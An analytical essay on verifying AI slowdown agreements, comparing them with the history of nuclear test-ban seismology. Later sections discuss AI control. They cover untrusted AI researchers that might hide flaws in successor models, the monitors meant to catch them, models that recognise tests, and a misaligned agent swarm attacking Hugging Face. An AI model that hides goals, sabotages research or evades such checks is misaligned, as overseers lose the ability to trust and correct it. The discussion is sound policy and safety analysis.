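Employees can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. They might know about an undeclared data centre, a secret method for training with fewer chips, or a new model that a company uses only internally. If a hidden project needs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. That chance falls to 18% if the project needs only 20 people, or if fear of punishment cuts each of the 200 people's chance of reporting to 0.1%. Whistleblowing is therefore probably weaker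 evidence about an authoritarian state.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine such methods into six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people. They caution that engineers have not yet built or stress-tested some of the technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart of MIRI also judge many of the ideal technical solutions infeasible for now, but they think access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Inspections could therefore start as soon as the two governments allowed them, and better hardware could follow years later.

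In the opening race example, the leader abandoned an agreement if its rival had more than a one-in-ten chance of cheating successfully. Suppose each method has an independent 50% chance of catching a cheat. Three methods together would miss a cheat 12.5% of the time, which is too often, and four would miss one about 6% of the time. But the methods may fail together, because a secret data centre full of unregistered chips would escape the register, the fingerprints and the signed statements. Whistleblowers and national intelligence services are therefore valuable even where the technical checks are good.

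None of this deals well with algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today, which is more than GPT-4's training used. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But researchers need few chips to work on better algorithms, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban. Without the ban, governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

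### Amodei's ladder of agreements

*The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, describes how Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments from most to least feasible. The last two columns below add what each agreement would require from inspectors and how much time it might provide.

| Agreement | What inspectors would need to know | Time it could add |
|---|---|---|
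| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether developers and governments prevent those uses | None |
| Testing before release, possibly through a global standards body | Whether developers ran the tests and what the results justify | The length of the tests |
| A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | How much AI is speeding up research inside each company | More when AI speeds up research more |
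| Full pacing or a pause | Whether anybody is training beyond the limit | As long as the agreement holds |

Amodei argues that a speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make development much safer. He compares it to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

A speed limit is less demanding than a pause, but inspectors would have to measure a speed-up that happens inside a company and may need few extra chips. Even working inside Anthropic, METR could narrow the company's speed-up only to between 1.3 and 3 times. If a treaty allowed a doubling, that range would not show whether Anthropic had complied. Large training runs are easier to see, so a pause might be easier to verify, even though Amodei thinks it is the hardest agreement to reach.

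A fixed waiting period would be moderately hard to check. Inspectors would need to know when a model finished training and whether the company used it for research during the next 90 days. Computer logs could show some of that, but a company could keep a second copy of the model on other machines.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The two governments have so far agreed to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while Beijing calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

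On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards the second item on Amodei's list. An incident channel could also help, because a government that learns quickly about an escaped model is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But neither measure requires anyone to delay a model.

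Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their technological lead. The agreement may reduce the danger of an accidental war, but counting chips could not verify it, because a count would not show whether a person or a program had made a military decision.

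According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but Xi and Trump announced no major breakthrough. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Their public statements about AI were further apart. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's position sounds more favourable to a delay, but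 countries can coordinate on safety without stopping training, and China gives up little by calling for restraint while it is behind.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown is possible in theory but that the cooperation it needs is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Events since September support her view of the near future. In ten weeks, the two governments set up ways to exchange information but announced no limit on AI development and no inspections.

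### Whether China would cheat

Many Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues partly answer this doubt by arguing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it into starting. If they are right, China has less reason to cheat now than it would have later. But a government's apparent intentions can change quickly, so the agreement would still need inspections.

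The American lead provides some protection against cheating. Suppose both countries stop while the United States is 7 months ahead, and China secretly continues at half speed because it has to hide its chips. China would need 14 months to catch up, so inspectors who took 6 months to discover the project would still be in time. The United States could then resume work while still ahead. Theft would shorten the 14 months, since China could catch up at once by stealing an American model.

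China would have no such protection. If the United States cheated, it would move further ahead from the first day, and it could hide a training run among its larger stock of advanced chips. Beijing may therefore need stricter inspections than Washington does. It also has reasons to doubt American motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a Fudan University research centre, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it called in June for developers to slow down.

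Inspections work best long before the end of a race, because a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush, as in Tan's model. The two governments would do better to build the register and admit inspectors while the agreed limit is still far below any decisive level of capability. Both sides would then have time to respond to a single violation.

### Whether export controls make an agreement less likely

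American export controls are meant to extend the lead, and they seem to have some effect. Bessent says the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best China can buy with a licence. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If controls on rented computing and stronger defences against distillation extend the lead from 6 months to 9, American developers would have 3 more months to run checks.

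But controls also antagonize China, which would have to agree to a longer delay. In 2025 the two countries reached an understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complained that the minerals were not arriving as promised, and the November rule then imposed new restrictions three days before the leaders met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

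Export controls could also make an agreement harder to check. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, and Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own. Americans can trace Nvidia's sales through company and customs records. They would know much less about chips that China designs, makes and uses at home, unless China opened its factories to inspectors.

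The November dispute did not stop the talks. Xi called for coordination on AI safety within days of the new rule, and both leaders kept their plans for December. Washington could also relax the controls by licensing more chips for data centres that admit inspectors. That would give China a reason to accept a register, but also more computing power with which to catch up if the agreement failed.

Whether the controls are worth the harm they do to diplomacy depends on how much delay an agreement could provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls add 3 months to the lead but cut the chance of an agreement from 20% to 10%. If the agreement would provide 12 months, the controls reduce the expected delay from it by 1.2 months, which is less than the 3 months they add. They lose more time than they add if the agreement would provide more than 30 months. And if Washington never feels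 far enough ahead to slow down, the extra 3 months add nothing to the time for verification.

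## The nuclear test ban: a verification gap that did close

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In the late 1950s both governments said they wanted to stop testing, but neither trusted the other, and scientists could not reliably recognise a secret underground explosion. Seismologists needed about ten years to work out how, but the pause in testing lasted less than three.

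### What seismologists could tell in 1958

An explosion in the air or the sea produces sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up from far away. An explosion deep underground may produce only seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. Monitors therefore have to detect the waves and then identify what caused them. According to Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, written for the US National Security Council, the American system of the time could detect almost every underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.)

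Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to discuss whether a test ban could be monitored. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). They accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, which used the P-wave, the first wave to arrive. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slipping along a fault pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground first moves down at some stations.

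Western delegates estimated that existing stations could detect and identify 90% of explosions of 20 kilotons or more, but only 5% of those of one kiloton or more. American physicists calculated that reaching 90% at one kiloton would take about 650 stations, a number the Soviet delegation would not accept. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 control posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

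A report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would still look like explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to rule out a test. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to be able to veto inspections.

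### A moratorium of 34 months

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing around the time formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958. Each had just carried out an extensive series of tests, and data from the American series nearly ended the talks. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that the planned network would reach 90% identification at a yield closer to 20 kilotons than to five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the true number in those two countries was about zero.

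Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could detect. He also apparently relied on a formula that relates an explosion's magnitude m to its yield Y in kilotons:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log<sub>10</sub> Y.

In this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. According to later measurements, it corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, because P-waves travel more efficiently from there. A network that could recognise events of magnitude 4.75 would therefore have caught much smaller Soviet tests than American officials believed.

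Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, produced another discouraging result. He calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This technique, called decoupling, might weaken the signal by a factor of 300, though a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat.

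Better seismology would not have saved the moratorium. France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It had obviously been preparing for some time, and an American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The US government, by contrast, had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test.

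The moratorium also delayed some of the verification work. American seismologists planned to study small underground nuclear explosions, but the United States postponed the explosions because the two sides could not agree on safeguards to stop weapons designers from benefiting. Until testing resumed, the seismologists had to use chemical explosives instead.

### Twenty inspections or three

Because seismologists could not identify every event, the negotiators argued about how many sites inspectors could visit. In 1960 the United States proposed to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. It expected to make 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events. The Soviet Union, which feared that inspectors would spy, offered three inspections.

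In March 1962 the US government saw no significant change in what countries could detect on their own, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. But by that summer, with better earthquake records, American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Three inspections would have covered 20 to 30% of these, close to the share the United States had wanted in 1960. President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3.

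The comparison makes the Soviet offer look somewhat better than it was, because the United States now also wanted to ban smaller tests, which are easier to confuse with earthquakes. Still, research had reduced the need for inspections more than it had narrowed the political dispute. Even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections, Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban.

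### Banning what each side could check

In July 1963 the three governments set aside underground tests and agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, has no verification provisions because the governments assumed that each could detect violations with its own instruments.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been the first reason for wanting a ban. France and China refused to sign, but they too eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. Weapons development continued through underground testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty only on condition that the United States kept testing extensively underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. With less fallout, the public also had less reason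 to demand a complete ban.

### The science catches up

By then the US government was funding seismology heavily. Before 1960 the field had received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year, roughly 26 times as much, and the government provided it. The resulting programme, Project Vela, included a network of about 125 standardised stations, most outside the United States. The government had a reason to fund this work even without a treaty, because it wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing.

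The experts' method of identification proved unreliable, because background vibrations often hide the first movement of the ground. A better method compares P-waves with surface waves, which spread along the ground. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than shallow earthquakes with equally strong P-waves. In data from Nevada, the average difference was 0.8 units of magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the earthquakes' surface waves were 10<sup>0.8</sup>, or about six, times as strong. Some of the early evidence for this method appeared in 1963, too late to affect the negotiations.

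Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, although nobody had built the network that the experts proposed. That network would have made monitoring about ten times better still. Gaps in the science therefore help explain why there was no complete ban during roughly the first ten years, although more inspections could have partly made up for them. These gaps do not explain most of the delay from then until 1996.

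### Decades in which politics was the obstacle

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty stalled in the Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating and did not take effect until 1990.

Differences in geology could make a country that kept the limit look like a cheat. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US National Academies, gives these formulas:

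Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> Y

Nevada: m = 4.05 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> Y

A legal explosion of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at more than 500 kilotons. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which helped settle how to estimate yields.

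Scientists also disagreed about how good monitoring had to be. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide its tests. But *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology can rule out very small explosions. That limit exists in principle, but it rules out a ban only if governments insist on certainty. Another Livermore paper, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, treated the level of risk each country would accept as a matter for political and military judgement.

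Meanwhile, seismologists from East and West met in Geneva from 1976 as the Group of Scientific Experts to prepare a monitoring system, and they designed and rehearsed an international exchange of seismic data. Full negotiations resumed in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The talks took less than three years because the Cold War was over and the methods were largely ready.

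The table shows how the thresholds for underground explosions fell. The 2012 figures are detection thresholds, but the National Research Council expects identification thresholds to be similar in many regions.

| Date and network | Size of explosion | What seismologists could do, or thought they could |
|---|---|---|
| 1958, existing stations | 20 kilotons | Detect and identify 90% |
| 1958, the experts' proposed network | 5 kilotons | Detect and identify 90% |
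| 1959, the same network after new data | 20 kilotons | Detect and identify 90% |
| 1962, network in an American draft treaty | 1.5 to 3 kilotons in volcanic rock, 10 to 20 in loose soil | Detect |
| After the early 1960s, standardised stations | Magnitude 4.5, or about 1 to 4 kilotons depending on the site | Identify |
| 2012, distant stations | About 0.2 kilotons | Detect with 90% confidence |
| 2012, stations within 1,600 km | About 0.02 kilotons | Detect with 90% confidence |

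The 1996 treaty's monitoring system has more than 300 planned stations, which detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles or gases. Only three stations had passed certification by October 2000, but 264 had by February 2011. In a report for the Ploughshares Fund, Van der Vink puts the number of events analysts cannot resolve at less than about one a year, few enough for inspectors to visit.

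The US Senate refused to approve the treaty in 1999. In 2012, the National Research Council found that American and international monitoring had both become better than experts predicted in 1999. In most of the northern hemisphere's continents, a country would have to keep a test below one kiloton to have at least a 90% chance of hiding it from the open monitoring networks, even if it muffled the explosion in a cavity. Russia or China could learn something from a test that small. But to deploy a new type of strategic weapon beyond their past experience, they would probably need several tests above one kiloton, which monitors would probably detect. The verification gap has therefore closed for the tests that matter most to the strategic balance, though not for all tests.

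### The treaty in 2026

The treaty is not in force because 44 named countries have to ratify it and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In total, 179 countries have ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and there have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before that.

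Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from nuclear testing since the 1990s, but that this moratorium is now in doubt. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny, and told the Defense Department to begin testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

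It was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests American warheads, and that it constantly does so without nuclear explosions. A year later the government had still not clarified its intentions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect that if the United States conducted a full test, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

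Research on detection continues. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with chemical explosives meant to help detect muffled tests, the problem Latter raised in 1959. Diplomacy has made less progress. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at their November summit in Shenzhen but announced no arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

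### What carries over to AI

The seismologists' work was compliance verification, so it is a better guide to checking a limit on AI training than to checking whether a model is safe.

The signal seismologists had to detect also stayed the same. A five-kiloton explosion in a given rock produces the same waves today as in 1958, so better instruments and methods remained useful. A country could muffle the waves, but only by testing in an enormous underground cavity. In the 1960s, American engineers spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, and by 1965 they had not begun to build it. AI evaluators, by contrast, have to keep up with models that become more capable every few months and can sometimes recognise a test.

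Seismologists also had decades to close the gap, while AI developers' leads usually last only months. Because testing continued, seismologists could learn much of what they know from more than 1,500 underground explosions, but AI researchers cannot study catastrophic failures that way.

Governments could begin as the partial treaty did, by banning what they can check, such as very large training runs, and leaving the rest for later. But just as weapons designers moved their tests underground, AI developers could put more effort into better algorithms, which are much harder for inspectors to monitor. The ban would add time only to the extent that developers could not make up the lost progress in other ways.

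Governments can also fund verification research before they agree on any limit, as the United States did with seismology. This would shorten the time needed to develop verification methods, but governments might not use them once they exist. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing for more than twenty years after their seismologists could have monitored the ban they had discussed in 1963.

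## Whether the time on offer is enough, and whether a gap that stays open is permanent

Seismologists needed about ten years to learn how to monitor a nuclear test ban, and the testing moratorium of 1958 lasted less than three. Nobody can make the same comparison precisely for AI, because nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and published estimates range from a year to a century.

### How long the work might take

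Amodei gives the shortest figure, an "extra year or two". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend it on four kinds of work: fixing operational weaknesses such as leaky test environments, alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and better tests. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". But in his September essay he doesn't explain why the work would take a year or two rather than five. He also claims only that the work would greatly reduce the risk, not that it would produce evidence that a system is safe.

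In September Amodei worried that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If that counts as a critical level of capability, researchers would have 18 months to three years in total, including his extra time.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts plans by how much time politics would allow. In Plan A, a strong international agreement provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government makes a longer American lead a national security priority, and developers can spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, the company is unwilling to spend much of its lead, and a few safety staff do what they can. Each plan is meant to make the best use of the time available, and the figures don't estimate how much time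 is needed.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap for Plan C, which assumes a responsible leader that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The roadmap does not treat this lead as enough to ensure a high degree of safety, and it calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". The developer is not expected to learn exactly how large the risk is, so it would go ahead with the verification gap still open.

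In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, who worked on it, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains the choice of a decade in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and the reasons have little to do with how long the research takes. Agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculates that a government using the hidden 1.5% could reach runaway AI progress in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train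 dangerous models on hardware that inspectors can't find. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent.

So the decade is mainly an estimate of available time. The scenario's dates are also imprecise. Alexander describes about ten years of alignment research by AI systems as capable as the best human experts, but the scenario allows only about five, reaching such systems in the mid-2030s and handing over control around 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, calls the 2040 date a guess and argues that the pace should change as people learn how hard alignment is.

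Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comes closer to estimating how long the research itself would take. He writes that a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them "could easily take decades". He sets a high standard, based on industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. He was writing in December 2024, before AI systems could do much of the research.

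Some people want decades for other reasons. *AI 2040* includes a longer pause called Plan S. In the discussion of the scenario published by AI Futures Project, one commenter wants to gain more than 25 years, or to restrict computing power severely, which might add 15 to 30 years. Another wants humanity to become more intelligent first, perhaps through genetic engineering. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years. A third commenter would happily wait a century, hoping that the great powers of 2126 will be as friendly as France and Germany are now. These commenters are estimating how long people need to become wiser or more peaceful, and a safety test could be ready long before that.

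Different standards of proof explain part of the spread in estimates of how long to wait. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of safety work halves that chance. Two years bring it down to 5%, which fits Amodei's claim of a greatly reduced risk. Reaching 1% takes 4.3 years, and reaching 0.1% takes 7.6. If the work goes half as fast, reaching those last two levels takes 8.6 and 15.3 years. Two people who agree about how fast research advances can therefore disagree by several years about how long to wait.

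### Which plans fit the time available

A developer acting alone can delay for as long as its lead lasts, which is usually a few months. A national rule can hold back every American developer, but only while the United States is ahead of China, a lead that Epoch AI's figures put at 4 to 14 months. A statutory waiting period uses up that lead without adding to it. An international agreement provides time for as long as it lasts.

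| Plan or estimate | Time | Could one developer supply it? | Could a national rule? | Could an international agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Often | Usually | Yes |
| Amodei | 1 to 2 extra years | No | Only with an unusually long lead | Yes |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1 to 3 years | No | Only if the government extends the lead | Yes |
| *AI 2040* | About 10 years | No | No | If it lasts a decade |
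| Karnofsky | Possibly decades | No | No | Only if it is very durable |
| Severe limits on computing | 15 to 30 years | No | No | Only if it is very durable |
| Plan S | More than 25 years | No | No | Only if it is very durable |
| Longest pause proposed | About a century | No | No | Very unlikely |

Plan C fits the time a company has because its planners started from that time, and they still expect it to leave a large risk. Amodei's figure of a year or two is harder to fit. He argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. But if the United States is 7 months ahead and delays for 12 to 24 months while China continues at its old pace, it ends up 5 to 17 months behind. Keeping the lead through such a delay therefore requires either Chinese cooperation or much slower Chinese progress.

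Longer plans depend on agreements surviving. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 28% of lasting 25, and less than 1% of lasting a century. A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* proposes destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. Governments would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them after a collapse and could revive the agreement in the meantime. The reply was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would confer a much greater advantage in a world where everyone else had given theirs up.

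These figures are all judgements by people who also have a view on what the world should do. Nobody can check them yet, because no developer has finished a rigorous safety case for a frontier model. It is fairly clear that one company's lead is too short for anything but the least ambitious plan, but much less clear whether an agreement would have to last three years or thirty.

### Getting AI to do the work

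These estimates could be far too long if AI systems do most of the research. In *AI 2040* billions of them work on alignment, and Alexander expects tens of billions of researcher-years of effort. But people still have to understand and check the results. If the work would take people N years, AI speeds up most of it by a factor s, and a share c has to stay at human speed, the new total is

N × (c + (1 − c)/s).

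If N is ten years and AI speeds up everything except human checking a hundredfold, the work takes about five years if half of it is checking, about two years if a fifth is, and about seven months if a twentieth is. It would fit into the average American lead over China only in the last case. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, because human checking already takes up nearly all of the time.

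*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes checking as the likely limit on research in the Plan C roadmap. It says that smarter systems might not produce more usable research, because the developer would have to hold them back until people had understood the results.

AI also speeds up the work that makes models more dangerous. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the time needed for safety work and the time available for it shrink together. The roadmap therefore has the leading developer stop raising capabilities once its systems can, in principle, take over both kinds of research. The developer then uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy and leaves the rest for them to use once they take over the research.

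One objection is that the AI systems doing the research need to be verified too. A system with a hidden goal could write alignment research that looks sound but leaves a flaw in its successor. Alexander calls this a bootstraps problem and would treat the systems as untrusted. They work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, and people examine anything suspicious. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models under tight control to find out what they can do.

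With these methods, evaluators only have to show that a system could not escape or do serious damage if it were dishonest, which is easier than showing that it is honest. That is still a safety claim, and Alexander concedes that the methods would not control a superintelligence. They also prevent escape better than they prevent bad research. If reviewers find 90 of 100 errors deliberately planted in AI-written papers, they can estimate how often they miss errors of that kind, but they learn little about whether they would catch an error that a cleverer author designed to get past them.

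AI help should therefore save the most time on work that people can check easily, such as repairing software or building a detector and testing it on known cases, and the least on showing that a model has no hidden objective. Mowshowitz, though not fully convinced, calls it "super reasonable" to believe that AI researchers would inevitably miss key elements.

Better access for evaluators can also shorten the work. An embedded evaluator can examine a model's internal activity, which an outsider can't do however much time it has, but the data still needs interpreting. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Commercial demand for assurance is also limited, since customers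 pay for assurance against failures they would notice themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability should remain but isn't enough on its own.

Karnofsky suggests saving time by lowering the initial standard. Companies would adopt rough safety policies early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve products. This would put some protection in place years sooner. He would have critics focus less on a policy's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. But a revision can also weaken a policy, as it did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and critics who only counted revisions would treat that as progress.

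### What an impossibility proof rules out

None of this would help if verification were impossible in principle. Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan (2025) make one of the clearest arguments that it is in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, as trusted if people assume it is safe, and as AGI only if it always does at least as well as a human. They prove that no system can be all three.

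A simplified version of the proof uses a program, P, that queries the system about whether P will ever stop running. P runs forever if the system answers "it stops", and stops if the system answers "it never stops" or declines to answer. Either definite answer would be false, so a safe system has to decline, and P then stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out in a minute and correctly say that P stops. Because the person can solve a problem that the system cannot, the system is not AGI by the paper's definition.

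The theorem follows from strict definitions, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that real deployments may rely on more practical ones. A system can decline to answer one contrived question about itself and still be safe to use in a hospital, while one that never says anything false could still help a criminal. The theorem also assumes trust and doesn't address how people might come to have good reason for it.

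Finite evidence can give engineers reason to trust a system. If it completes n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand trials without a failure support a rate below about one in a thousand, and three million support a rate below about one in a million. No number of trials can establish a rate of zero, but a safety case needs only a rate low enough for the intended use.

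That calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises tests breaks this assumption. This is a far more serious obstacle than the theorem, but nobody has shown that it is permanent. Better methods of reading a model's internal activity might remove it.

### If the rivals vanished

One way to find out how much competition contributes to the gap is to ask whether it would close if a single developer had the same models, staff and costs, but no other company or country could overtake it.

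Less competition would probably close the part of the gap that comes from rushed testing. A developer without rivals could go back to giving testers six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It might also raise capabilities more slowly, so a suite of tests would stay useful for longer.

If competition ended, researchers would have more time to work on models that recognise tests, but they would still have to invent a method for verifying them. The thought experiment cannot show whether the gap would close after a year, after thirty years or not at all. No amount of time would produce a perfect checker for arbitrary programs.

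A developer without rivals would also have to want to wait. A monopolist that pays nothing for harm to outsiders still underspends on checks, and its investors still want revenue. So if a gap stayed open in a world without rivals, closing it might be impossible, or the developer might not care to do it. Rivals also have some benefits, such as giving a developer safety practices to copy.

The test ban is a rough real-world version of this thought experiment. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, when it settled for a partial ban. But governments did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, after the Cold War had ended. Competition had evidently been a large part of the problem, but removing it was not enough. The US Senate rejected the treaty three years later, even though the United States no longer had a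 rival as strong as the Soviet Union had been.

### Permanent, contingent or too late

Some people would call a gap permanent if it could close but competition always prevented it. Dasdan (2025) gives an argument for this view in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, though he writes about coordination in general, not verification. He identifies five conditions that together trap competitors: there are many independent actors, each one's choice harms the others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, all would be better off if everyone cooperated, and enforcement is difficult. He argues that AI development meets all five and that coordination is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

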